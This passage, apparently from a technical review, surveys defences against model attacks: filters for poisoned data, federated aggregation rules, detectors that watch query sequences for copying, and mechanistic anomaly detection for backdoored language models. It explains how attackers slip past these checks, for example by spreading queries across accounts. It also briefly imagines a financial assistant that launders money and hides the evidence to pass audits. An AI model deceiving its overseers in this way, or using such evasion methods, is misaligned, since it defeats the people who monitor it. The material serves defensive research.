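Raising the limit would create more false alarms, since clean classes often split almost evenly. Even at 35 percent, clustering wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 images, or about 3 percent of the training set, in two of the five runs on entirely clean CIFAR-10 data. Those counts would fit one clean class of 5,000 images splitting about 65 to 35 in one run and 70 to 30 in the other. Tamang suggests that some trained networks may separate natural subgroups within a class.

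The spectral score has no minority limit, and Tamang does not explain its collapse. Part of the decline comes from the percentile ranks, because every clean class has its own top-ranked images, which rank alongside the poison in the overall ranking. Even if all the poison ranked above all the clean images in the target class, the AUROC would be only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78 at the three poisoning rates. The first two measured values are not far below these ceilings, but the third, 0.545, is much lower than 0.78.

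Tran and colleagues' proof suggests a reason for the rest. The class mean lies between the means of the clean and poisoned groups, nearer to the larger group. If the two group means are one unit apart and ε is the poisoned fraction of the class, the clean mean is ε from the class mean and the poisoned mean is 1 − ε from it. The score squares these distances. When poison makes up 9 percent of the class, as it does at the 1 percent poisoning rate, the squares are about 0.01 for the clean group and 0.83 for the poisoned one. At 33 percent they are 0.11 and 0.44. At 50 percent both are 0.25, so the score can't distinguish the groups, however far apart they are. The proof excludes this case by requiring ε to be below one half.

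These studies also calculate their percentages differently. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, 10 percent meant 500 poisoned images, a tenth of the target class's original size. In Tamang's, 1 percent meant 500 images, and the original methods still do well at that rate.

### When something else divides the class

Clustering can also miss poison if the class has a more prominent division, which leaves the poison as a small minority within a cluster. Chen and colleagues tested for this by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class and poisoning it. Two-means clustering still separated the poison almost perfectly. They suggested that the network had never needed to tell the three digits apart, because all three shared a label, but had needed to distinguish them from the digits used as poison.

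That reasoning doesn't carry over to a model trained for several tasks at once. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) poisoned speech language models, which transcribe a recording and identify the speaker's gender, age and emotion. They planted a backdoor in each of the four tasks separately, using a typewriter click as the trigger, and applied activation clustering to the part of the model that processes sound. With two clusters, the method failed on all four tasks. In three of them, the recordings grouped by the speaker's gender, a distinction the model had learned to make. They did not in the gender task, where grouping by gender would have exposed the poison because it consisted of male voices labelled female.

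With four clusters, the poisoned recordings ended up in their own cluster in every task. But Fortier and colleagues found that number by trial and error, knowing which recordings they had poisoned. A defender would not know when to stop trying new numbers, and would have more clusters to choose from when deciding which one to remove. One cluster in the emotion task was mostly recordings of people saying the same sentence, which is unusual but harmless.

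In these failures, nobody had designed the poison to evade the filters. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) showed that poison designed to mix with clean examples in feature space can defeat filters that rely on separating the two.

### Krum and poisoned updates

In federated learning, the defender can't inspect the training data because the server receives only the participants' updates, which it usually averages. The server has to look for a minority group of updates instead.

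Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that no weighted average is safe. A single attacker who knows the other updates can choose one that gives the average any value at all. Their alternative, Krum, selects an update that lies close to many others. With n participants, of whom at most f are attackers, the score of update V_i is

s(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates V_j closest to V_i

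The server uses the update with the lowest score. Real updates are vectors that may contain millions of numbers, but this example uses single numbers. Suppose five participants send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 9.0, and the server allows for one attacker. Each score is then based on the 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 nearest updates.

| Update | Squared distances to the two nearest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 |
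| 1.1 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9.0 | 62.41 and 64 | 126.41 |

The two updates of 1.0 tie for the lowest score. Krum breaks ties by taking the participant with the smallest identification number, but the server uses 1.0 either way. The ordinary average would have been 2.6.

Limiting the sum to near neighbours keeps a distant update from influencing the choice. If each score covered all four other updates, 1.1 would have the lowest score (62.47, against 64.02 for 1.0) because it is the honest update closest to 9.0. Two cooperating attackers could exploit this if one sent a remote update and the other sent one near the resulting average.

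Krum's guarantee requires 2f + 2 < n, so it can tolerate one attacker among five participants or two among seven. Under this condition, Blanchard and colleagues prove that the chosen update points, on average, in roughly the direction that improves the model. The proof also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution and that their random variation is small compared with the improvement they point to. The guarantee doesn't rule out backdoors, because an update containing one can still lie close to the honest updates.

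### FLAME

Some later defences sorted updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one. This has the same fault as two-means on a clean class, because the server discards honest updates even when there is no attack. Two groups may also be too few if attackers plant several different backdoors, since some poisoned updates can be grouped with the honest ones.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *FLAME*, look for one group that contains more than half the participants and treat everyone outside it as an outlier. FLAME first compares the models W_i and W_j that each pair of participants sends back, using the cosine distance:

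c_ij = 1 − (W_i · W_j)/(‖W_i‖ ‖W_j‖)

FLAME compares models by cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vectors (1, 0) and (5, 0) have a distance of 0, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a distance of 1. An attacker therefore can't change the result by scaling a model up. FLAME then applies HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense regions and leaves isolated points unassigned, and requires a cluster to include at least n/2 + 1 of the n models.

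Two further steps limit the damage from poisoned models that remain. The server measures how far each participant's model has moved from the previous shared model, and shortens any change longer than the median to the median length. If the five numbers in the Krum example were these distances, the median would be 1.0 and the server would cut 9.0 to 1.0. It then averages the models and adds random noise to weaken any remaining backdoor.

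Noise alone would damage the model too much. Nguyen and colleagues showed this on a model that monitors the traffic of household devices, with 40 attackers among 100 participants. Using only noise, they could remove the backdoor completely, but the model's accuracy fell to 54.2 percent. After clustering and shortening the updates, they needed only a tenth of that noise, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent.

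The FLAME paper also compares FLAME with Krum and with Auror, a defence based on two-means clustering. In this test, the attackers trained a backdoor while limiting how far their models departed from honest ones. Without an attack or defence, accuracy was 92.2 percent on CIFAR-10 and 22.7 percent at predicting the next word in Reddit posts, a much harder task.

| Defence | CIFAR-10: backdoor success | CIFAR-10: accuracy | Reddit: backdoor success | Reddit: accuracy |
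|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 89.8% | 100% | 22.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 56.7% | 100% | 9.6% |
| Auror | 100% | 26.1% | 100% | 22.5% |
| FLAME | 0% | 91.9% | 0% | 22.3% |

Krum and Auror removed many honest updates but too few poisoned ones, which increased the attackers' share of what remained.

### Honest participants with unusual data

The participant who sent 9.0 in the Krum example might be an honest phone user who writes in a different language from the other four, and the scores would be the same. Krum's proof avoids this problem by assuming that honest updates come from one distribution, but participants in federated learning often have different kinds of data. In the Reddit test, where each participant's data came from a different user, Krum reduced accuracy from 22.6 to 9.6 percent.

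FLAME requires its main cluster to contain a majority of the models, so it can exclude a smaller group even if the models in that group resemble one another. If ten of a hundred hospitals treat only children, their models may point in a different direction from the rest and be treated as outliers in every round. The shared model would then learn little from those hospitals and might work worst for their patients.

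In favourable conditions, FLAME makes few such mistakes. In one experiment with 40 attackers among 100 participants, 95.2 percent of the models it excluded were poisoned, which corresponds to all 40 attackers and two honest participants. In a harder test, 80 attackers among 200 participants varied the amount of poison so that their models filled the gap between poisoned and honest ones. Judging by the reported rates, clustering admitted all 80 attackers and excluded about 80 of the 120 honest participants. Adding the shortening and noise to clustering reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to zero.

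*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) describes a newer defence that still requires the main cluster to include at least half the participants. The defence compresses the models before comparing them, and the paper acknowledges that some poisoned models may remain in the cluster.

Nguyen and colleagues also varied how much participants' data differed by giving each participant a larger or smaller share of images from a single CIFAR-10 class. When the differences were very large, clustering no longer identified the poisoned models, because honest models differed from each other too. The noise still kept the backdoor from working, and accuracy fell only from 91.9 to 91.0 percent when each participant had images of just one class. These figures are averages over the whole test set, taken late in training, so participants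 whose models FLAME excluded could have lost more accuracy.

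## Watching sequences of queries

Clustering finds poison by comparing the items in a training set, or in a round of updates, with one another. The operator of an online model can likewise compare the queries the model receives, which may reveal an attack even when each query looks ordinary on its own.

An attacker who can't see inside a model has to find an adversarial example by trial and error. If the service returns only a label, one answer reveals very little, so the attacker submits many slight variations of one picture and notes where the label changes. Some attacks, such as NES, sample points around the current image to estimate which change would help most, then take a small step. The Boundary attack starts from a picture that the model already puts in the desired class and moves it along the edge of that class towards the original picture. Both produce long runs of near-copies.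 *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary photographs.

Attackers trying to copy a model produce a different pattern of queries, because they want answers from all over the input space. Early copying attacks often started with a few natural images and made synthetic ones by altering each earlier image by a fixed amount. The distances between these synthetic images cluster around a few values set by the attacker's step size, while the distances between an ordinary customer's images vary much more.

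### PRADA and the distances between a client's queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, used this bunching to detect copying. Their detector keeps a separate record for each client:

1. The model assigns the new query to a class.
2. The detector finds the Euclidean distance from the query to the nearest stored query of the same class, and adds this distance to a list, D.
3. It stores the query only if the distance is above a threshold, which is the mean of the nearest distances among the stored queries minus one standard deviation. This saves memory by leaving out near-duplicates.
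4. Once D holds more than 100 distances, the detector drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest look normally distributed.

The test is the Shapiro–Wilk test, whose statistic is

W = (Σ a_i d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (d_i − d̄)²

Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the mean distance, and the constants a_i come from the values expected in a normal sample. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed and lower when they bunch together. The detector flags the client if W falls below a threshold δ.

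Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest client's queries to be normally distributed because the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, is almost normally distributed. But PRADA uses the distance from each query to the nearest earlier one, which is a different quantity, so the support for its test comes from experiments.

PRADA was tested on a model for MNIST digits and one for German road signs (GTSRB). The Tramèr attack begins with random images and then searches for the boundaries between classes. The other three attacks begin with natural images and switch to synthetic ones. The table shows how many queries each attack made before PRADA flagged it.

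| Model and threshold | False-positive rate | Tramèr | Papernot | T-RND | COLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Road signs, δ = 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Road signs, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Road signs, δ = 0.94 | 0.1%, without image sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

The false-positive rate is the share of 50-query blocks from simulated honest clients that triggered an alarm. PRADA missed T-RND at the lower thresholds because the attack's large steps happened to produce distances like those between natural road-sign images.

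Most detections came soon after the attacker changed method, which happened after 100 queries on the digits, 430 on the road signs and 5,000 in the Tramèr attack. By then the attacker had answers to all the earlier queries. An attacker who uses only natural images never makes this change. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to one such attack, KnockoffNets, which copied a CIFAR-10 classifier by sending it pictures from CIFAR-100.

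After 6,000 queries, PRADA's record of each client took up 1 to 2 megabytes for the digit model and about 30 megabytes for the road-sign model. A service with a few hundred clients would need a few gigabytes.

### Distance to stored queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, looked for the near-copies that a search for adversarial examples produces. An encoder network E turns each query into 256 numbers. Its training brings a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies close together and pushes different pictures apart. The score is the mean distance to the 50 nearest stored queries from the same user:

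s(x) = (1/50) Σ_j ‖E(x) − E(q_j)‖

This nearest-neighbour detector flags a query that is too close to earlier ones, whereas such detectors normally flag inputs that are far from the reference data. Chen, Carlini and Wagner set the threshold so that if a user submitted the CIFAR-10 training images in random order, 0.1 percent of them would raise an alarm.

The NES attack needed an average of 325,200 queries to produce one adversarial example and triggered 6,377 detections. The Boundary attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288. These counts are about as high as they could be, because the detector clears the user's record after each detection and then needs 50 stored queries before it can flag another. It can therefore flag at most one query in 51, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains. For the Boundary attack, that limit is 14,720 divided by 51, or about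 288.6 detections.

All of these attacks eventually succeeded. The detector is meant to make them harder to carry out, since the service closes the account at each detection and the attacker has to open another. The most effective attack that Chen, Carlini and Wagner designed to evade detection still triggered 97 detections per adversarial example.

The encoder makes evasion harder. When the attacker strongly changed the brightness of each query, the detector flagged the attack 481 times per adversarial example, compared with 60 for a version that measured distance between pixels. The encoder also saves storage, because each query takes up only 512 bytes. If a user sent 1,800 queries a minute for 100 hours, the stored queries would take up 5.5 gigabytes, which cost about 14 US cents a month at 2019 prices.

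### Blacklight's fingerprints

Blacklight also looks for near-copies, but it compares each query with those from all users. To make this fast, it reduces each image to a short fingerprint. For a CIFAR-10 image, the steps are:

1. Round the pixel values in steps of 50, which removes very small changes.
2. Write the image's 3,072 values in a row and slide a window of 20 values along it, which gives 3,053 overlapping segments.
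3. Compute a hash of each segment. This is a number produced by a one-way function together with a secret value. Identical segments give identical hashes, but an attacker can't work back from a hash to the segment.
4. Sort the hashes by size and keep the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the query if it shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint.

Changing one rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 segments, or 0.7 percent, so the fingerprint usually stays the same. Two unrelated photographs share hardly any segments. With the threshold at 25, fewer than 0.1 percent of normal test images triggered an alarm. Lowering the threshold to 15 increased that share to 0.74 percent on CIFAR-10.

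The service rejects a flagged query but leaves the account open, so an honest user loses one answer to a false alarm. Li and colleagues compared this approach with Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector on CIFAR-10. They assumed that a banned attacker would continue from a new account, and they stopped each attack after 100,000 queries. The ECO attack doesn't estimate gradients, and HSJA is a faster version of the Boundary attack.

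| Attack | Queries flagged, Chen, Carlini and Wagner | Queries flagged, Blacklight | Attacks succeeding, Chen, Carlini and Wagner | Attacks succeeding, Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, using probabilities | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, using labels only | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HSJA | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

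The figures in the second column are low because the record is cleared after each detection, so only one query in 51, or 1.96 percent, is flagged. Blacklight doesn't need to clear its record, since its search time hardly depends on how many fingerprints it has stored. It flagged four of the attacks within six queries on average, and the Boundary attack after 28.

A fingerprint of 50 hashes takes at most 1,600 bytes, so a million queries need less than 2 gigabytes. The service still has to empty the database from time to time. If it emptied the database daily, an attacker who stopped at each rejection and waited for the next reset would need about three years with HSJA, the fastest of the five attacks.

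### Many accounts, repetitive customers and offline attacks

An attacker can divide the queries among many accounts. PRADA begins testing only after 100 distances, so a copying attack of 1,600 queries spread evenly over 16 accounts would finish before PRADA tested any of them. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's detector has the same weakness, and its protection depends on how hard it is to get new accounts. Needing 97 accounts may be a real obstacle if each requires a valid credit card, but it may not be if the attacker can buy accounts in bulk.

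Pooling queries across accounts solves the problem for Blacklight because two near-copies match no matter which accounts sent them. It would help PRADA less, since the distances between an attacker's queries would be hard to pick out among those of thousands of honest clients.

Honest clients can also send near-copies. A self-driving car, for example, photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 pictures each, and the threshold that caught all four copying attacks on the road-sign model produced many false alarms. The other two detectors' low false-positive rates were measured on standard collections of mostly unrelated images, so they don't show how often those detectors would wrongly flag video frames or a customer who resubmits an edited photograph.

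Choosing a better threshold can't remove this conflict entirely. Allowing near-copies to differ more also causes more pairs of honest queries to count as near-copies. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on the detection rate from this trade-off. Later re-evaluations found that detectors of this kind protect much less well against attackers who adapt their queries than the original tests suggested.

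Some attacks leave almost no sequence of queries to examine. The attacker trains a substitute model, finds an adversarial example for it offline, and submits only the finished image, which often fools the real model too. In Chen, Carlini and Wagner's test, FGSM images prepared this way succeeded 73.8 percent of the time. As a separate defence, they recommend training the model on adversarial images made with several other models. This reduced the success rate to 14.4 percent but raised the error rate on normal images from 7.8 to 14.6 percent.

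### Distillation of language models

The largest reported cases of copying now involve distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling the company's Claude models without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account on average, which an ordinary business customer could easily reach.

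The post gives an example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. One such request is unremarkable, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The post lists heavy volume in a few subjects, repetitive structure and content useful for training as the main signs. Some accounts also shared payment methods and synchronized their traffic. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation queries with unrelated customers' requests, which made the pattern weaker within each account.

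These signs describe a collective anomaly, but the post doesn't give a method that others could test. Anthropic says it has built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting systems", but doesn't explain how they compute a score, what thresholds they use or how often they are wrong. It attributed the campaigns to particular companies mainly through IP addresses, request metadata and similar evidence, which is closer to ordinary investigation than to anomaly detection.

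In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, extended the accusation to six companies. In their joint advisory, they recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also ask AI companies, cloud platforms and resellers to combine their records, because the campaigns spread their queries across providers as well as accounts. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, had already urged policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models.

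Some campaigns seek the reasoning a model produces before its final answer, which companies usually keep hidden. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes one that had begun by early July. The operators obtained the reasoning by manipulating their exchanges with the model, without breaking into any database.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence suggesting that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers obtain by about 90 to 99 percent. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that the classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, and that customers may have to pay for legitimate requests that the system blocks. The 90 to 99 percent figure is a reduction in data obtained, not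 a true-positive rate, and Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises.

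## Detecting unusual processing inside a model

A copying attack needs a long series of queries, but a single query can trigger a backdoor. The resulting answer may look ordinary, so a defender has to detect the attack by examining how the model reached that answer.

Suppose a backdoored image classifier answers "airplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard pattern. Features such as wings produce this answer for a photograph of an airplane, while the pattern produces it for a photograph of a dog with the checkerboard in one corner. "Airplane" is one of the classifier's normal answers, and it may be equally confident in both cases. If someone adds the pattern to a photograph of an airplane, the answer is correct, so comparing it with the true label doesn't reveal the backdoor.

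### The usual reason for an output

In mechanistic anomaly detection, the defender tries to tell whether a model produced an output for the same reasons as usual. Paul Christiano posed the general problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the attempt to find out what a model knows when its output can't be trusted.

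Christiano gives the example of a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. In the reference data, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. If a robber swaps it for a fake or tampers with the cameras, the model might correctly predict that the cameras will still show a diamond, but for a different reason than usual.

An ordinary anomaly detector flags unusual inputs, whereas this kind flags inputs that the model processes in an unusual way. The two kinds can flag different inputs, since a model may process a strange photograph normally and an unremarkable one abnormally.

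Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the small example of a program that accepts three positive integers a, b and c if max(a, b) = max(b, c). It usually accepts because b is at least as large as the other two, as in (5, 9, 2), where both maxima are 9. It accepts (7, 3, 7) only because a happens to equal c. Neyman also imagines a financial assistant that earns a reward for legal profits. It could make good trades, or launder money and hide the evidence well enough to pass the legal check. If the concealment is good enough, the defender can't detect the laundering from the assistant's actions and may have to look inside the model.

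A real model usually has many reasons for its outputs, and the reference data may include some bad ones. Christiano suggests setting a limit, ε, on how much of the normal behaviour bad reasons could account for. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour might be the complete set of good ones. The detector flags an output if one of these sets does not explain it. For example, three reasons might account for 70, 29 and 1 percent of the normal cases. With ε at 2 percent, the two common reasons might be the only good ones, so the detector flags outputs that arise from the rare one. With ε at 0.5 percent, the set must include all three, so the detector does not flag those outputs.

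This rule can flag good behaviour too. If the reference data contains no robbery attempts and an AI system later stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a new reason, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

Christiano had no precise definition of an explanation, so nobody could run this procedure on a real model. The experiments that followed use statistics instead of explanations. They measure a model's internal activity on trusted examples and score new inputs by how much the activity differs. This is less ambitious than the monitoring that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) outlines, in which software breaks a language model's internal activity into features, describes each in words and traces how they produce the next word. A mechanistic anomaly detector doesn't need descriptions because it only has to detect a difference, which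 people can then investigate.

### Quirky language models

Testing such a detector requires a model with two known ways of reaching an answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) further trained language models to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. Bob's rule for addition is to add one to the first digit of the correct sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36. His rule for geography is that a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero, which gives the right answer for Tokyo and the wrong one for New York.

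Mallen and colleagues built their detector from Alice's questions in the easiest quarter of each data set and tested it on both characters' questions in the hardest quarter. This split imitates a situation in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not to hard ones. A Mahalanobis detector separated Bob's questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of up to 0.95.

However, every trusted prompt contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well by noticing that the name was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) removed this clue in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a study for the research group EleutherAI. They used 16 names for correct answers and 16 for faulty ones. The trusted examples contained four of the "correct" names, and the test examples contained only names missing from the trusted set, so an unfamiliar name no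 longer indicated a faulty rule. With Mistral 7B, the Mahalanobis detector then improved only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and did much worse on many other tasks.

Johnston and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each task separately and tried many features. The table gives the best average AUROC for each feature when the detector learned only from trusted examples.

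| Feature | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the inner layers | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution: estimated effect on the answer of altering each attention head | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Probe shift: estimated effect of such alterations on a small classifier that predicts the answer | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Sparse autoencoder: activations rewritten as many features, few of them active at once | not reported | 0.737 |
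| Normalising flow applied to the activations | not reported | 0.737 |
| Probe trained to tell misconceptions from correct statements | 0.642 | not reported |
| Change in the answer when the prompt suggests "no" and repeats the question | 0.506 | not reported |

For activations, attribution and probe shift, the local outlier factor gave the best results, slightly ahead of the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral. For the sparse autoencoder, the best score was the number of active features that had never been active on a trusted example.

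### The quantum entropy score

In a second setting, which Johnston and colleagues call offline, the detector could also learn from the whole test set, without labels. This resembles the situation of a company that collects suspicious cases and improves its detector over time. The online setting in the table above resembles the situation of a company that has to catch the first bad case as it happens.

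The best offline score was quantum entropy, adapted from SPECTRE, the filter for poisoned training data. Here the defender has trusted examples, so the detector can whiten the activations with the covariance of those examples and doesn't need a robust estimate. If the whitened test activations have a variance well above 1 in some direction, something new is probably happening there, and quantum entropy, like SPECTRE's score, gives that direction extra weight.

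Suppose the whitened test data have a variance of 1 along one feature and 3 along another. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean. With SPECTRE's formula and settings, their quantum entropy scores are about 0.07 and 3.93. The second point scores higher because it lies along the direction in which the test data vary too much.

The average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. Two other offline scores, which compare Gaussians fitted to the trusted and test data, reached 0.828 and 0.778 on Mistral. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

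| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.000 on each | 1.000 on each |
| Squaring | not reported | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Population of a city | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| Science questions | 0.637 | 0.386 |

Llama's average is lower partly because it includes three tasks (hemispheres, implication and science questions) on which Llama had not learned to answer differently for the two groups of names. A detector is unlikely to find a faulty rule that the model isn't using. Without those tasks, Llama's average is about 0.90. That average still includes the population task, on which Llama did learn the faulty rule but the detector was close to chance.

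Another problem with the science questions was that the correct answer was "true" for over 99 percent of the easy examples and "false" for over 99 percent of the hard ones, so nearly every test example differed from the trusted set for a harmless reason. The population task had a similar reversal, yet the detector separated the two groups perfectly on Mistral.

The detectors worked even when the faulty rule gave the correct answer. On Mistral, quantum entropy had an AUROC of 0.926 when the faulty rule and the correct method gave the same answer, and 0.964 when they gave different ones. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to achieve this, but the detector may sometimes have responded to the type of name rather than to how the model worked out its answer. For modular addition, it separated the two groups of names perfectly even though Mistral never properly learned the faulty rule.

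Trying more features helped less than one might hope. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's results had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor's and 0.99 with the sparse autoencoder's. Attribution had a lower correlation of 0.60, but simply combining it with activations did not improve detection. No detector worked for both models on all tasks. Johnston and colleagues suggest that simple detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm, and that high-stakes uses need better methods and more realistic tests.

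### Functional attribution

Most of these detectors depend on activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, by Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, instead tests whether two inputs rely on the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training. If two inputs use the same mechanism, a small change to the weights should affect the model's performance on both similarly.

The idea comes from influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour on some other input. The classical formula is

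influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ

Here ∇ℓ records how the loss (the model's error) on the training example changes with each weight, ∇φ does the same for the behaviour of interest, and H describes the curvature of the total training loss. For neural networks H usually has no inverse, and even approximations are expensive. A newer version avoids the inverse by varying the weights at random and measuring how the two quantities vary together. Lyons Keenan and colleagues replace the training examples with trusted examples, since a defender may not have the training data. They also replace the true label with the model's own answer, because nobody has labelled the inputs that arrive in use. For an image classifier, the method works as follows:

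1. Run the model on all trusted and test images and record its answers.
2. Change the weights slightly.
3. Compute the loss on each image, which is −ln of the probability that the altered model gives to the original answer.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that each image has a list of losses. The experiments used 2,000 changes and discarded the first 250.
5. Compute the correlation between the test image's losses and those of each trusted image.
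6. Average the correlations within each class, and keep the highest average. Flag the image if this is too low.

Suppose a trusted airplane has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 over four changes. A new airplane with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with it. A dog with the checkerboard pattern might have losses of 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0. The detector flags the dog if its losses don't correlate with those of any other class either. Language models have no classes, so the method averages over all trusted examples.

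The weight changes are not completely random. Each one follows the rule

w_new = w − (ε/2)[(nβ/m)∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε η

where w* is the trained model's weights, L is the loss on a random batch of m out of n further clean examples, and η is random noise. The constant ε sets the size of the step. The term with β keeps the model good at its normal task, and the term with γ pulls the weights back towards their trained values. The method therefore explores many slightly different models that all still work.

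### Why a backdoor might respond differently

Lyons Keenan and colleagues explain the method in terms of sharp and flat directions. Changing the weights in a sharp direction quickly alters the loss on trusted inputs, while changing them in a flat direction barely affects it. They assume that a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact, since ordinary testing would otherwise expose it, and that a mechanism using sharp directions would disturb normal behaviour. If both assumptions hold, the backdoor must lie mostly in flat directions.

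For small changes, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and z′ is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′)

where H is now the curvature of the loss on trusted data and I is the identity matrix. If the loss on one input changes only in sharp directions and the loss on the other only in flat ones, this expression is zero. In a model with two weights, for example, one might affect only the losses on normal airplanes and the other only the losses on triggered pictures. Random changes to the first weight would then move the losses on all normal airplanes together and leave the triggered pictures alone.

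The separation is less clean in practice. The researchers checked it on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough for them to calculate the full curvature. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90 percent of the gradient's energy (its squared length) for clean images, compared with 1,605 directions for triggered images. Their formula predicts that detection will work when a certain ratio is above 1, and here it was 1.15. The approximation also assumes that the loss curves in every direction. This isn't true of real neural networks, so the researchers offer it as intuition rather than a proof for such models.

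### Results on planted backdoors

The main experiments used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, and covered 25 combinations of data set and attack, with 5 percent of the training data poisoned. Unlike filters that clean a training set, a run-time detector receives the finished model and has to recognise the trigger when it appears in an input. STRIP, an earlier run-time detector, blends each incoming picture with many clean ones. Blending usually changes the classifier's answer, but a strong trigger keeps the answer the same.

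The comparison used the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

rating = (1 + fall in attack success − fall in accuracy) / 2

A defence that has no effect scores 0.5. One that lowers attack success from 98 to 3 percent but also lowers accuracy from 93 to 89 percent scores (1 + 0.95 − 0.04)/2, or about 0.96. Flagging a clean image counts as an error, so false alarms lower the rating.

The best of three versions of functional attribution averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for STRIP, the next best method. That version also penalises differences in the size of the losses. The other two averaged 0.91 and 0.89. A fourth version, which compares all the test images with one another, reached 0.97 but can't assess each image as it arrives. For all the run-time detectors, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest rating, which a defender who has never seen the attack couldn't do. With only 0.1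 percent of the training data poisoned, functional attribution averaged 0.63 and the best alternative averaged 0.59.

In language models, the researchers planted backdoors that made the model reply with a fixed hostile sentence. The trigger was either simple, a tag in the prompt, or complex, a biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. The table shows the AUROC. TED examines how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer.

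| Model and trigger | Training samples | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, equal-length vectors | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
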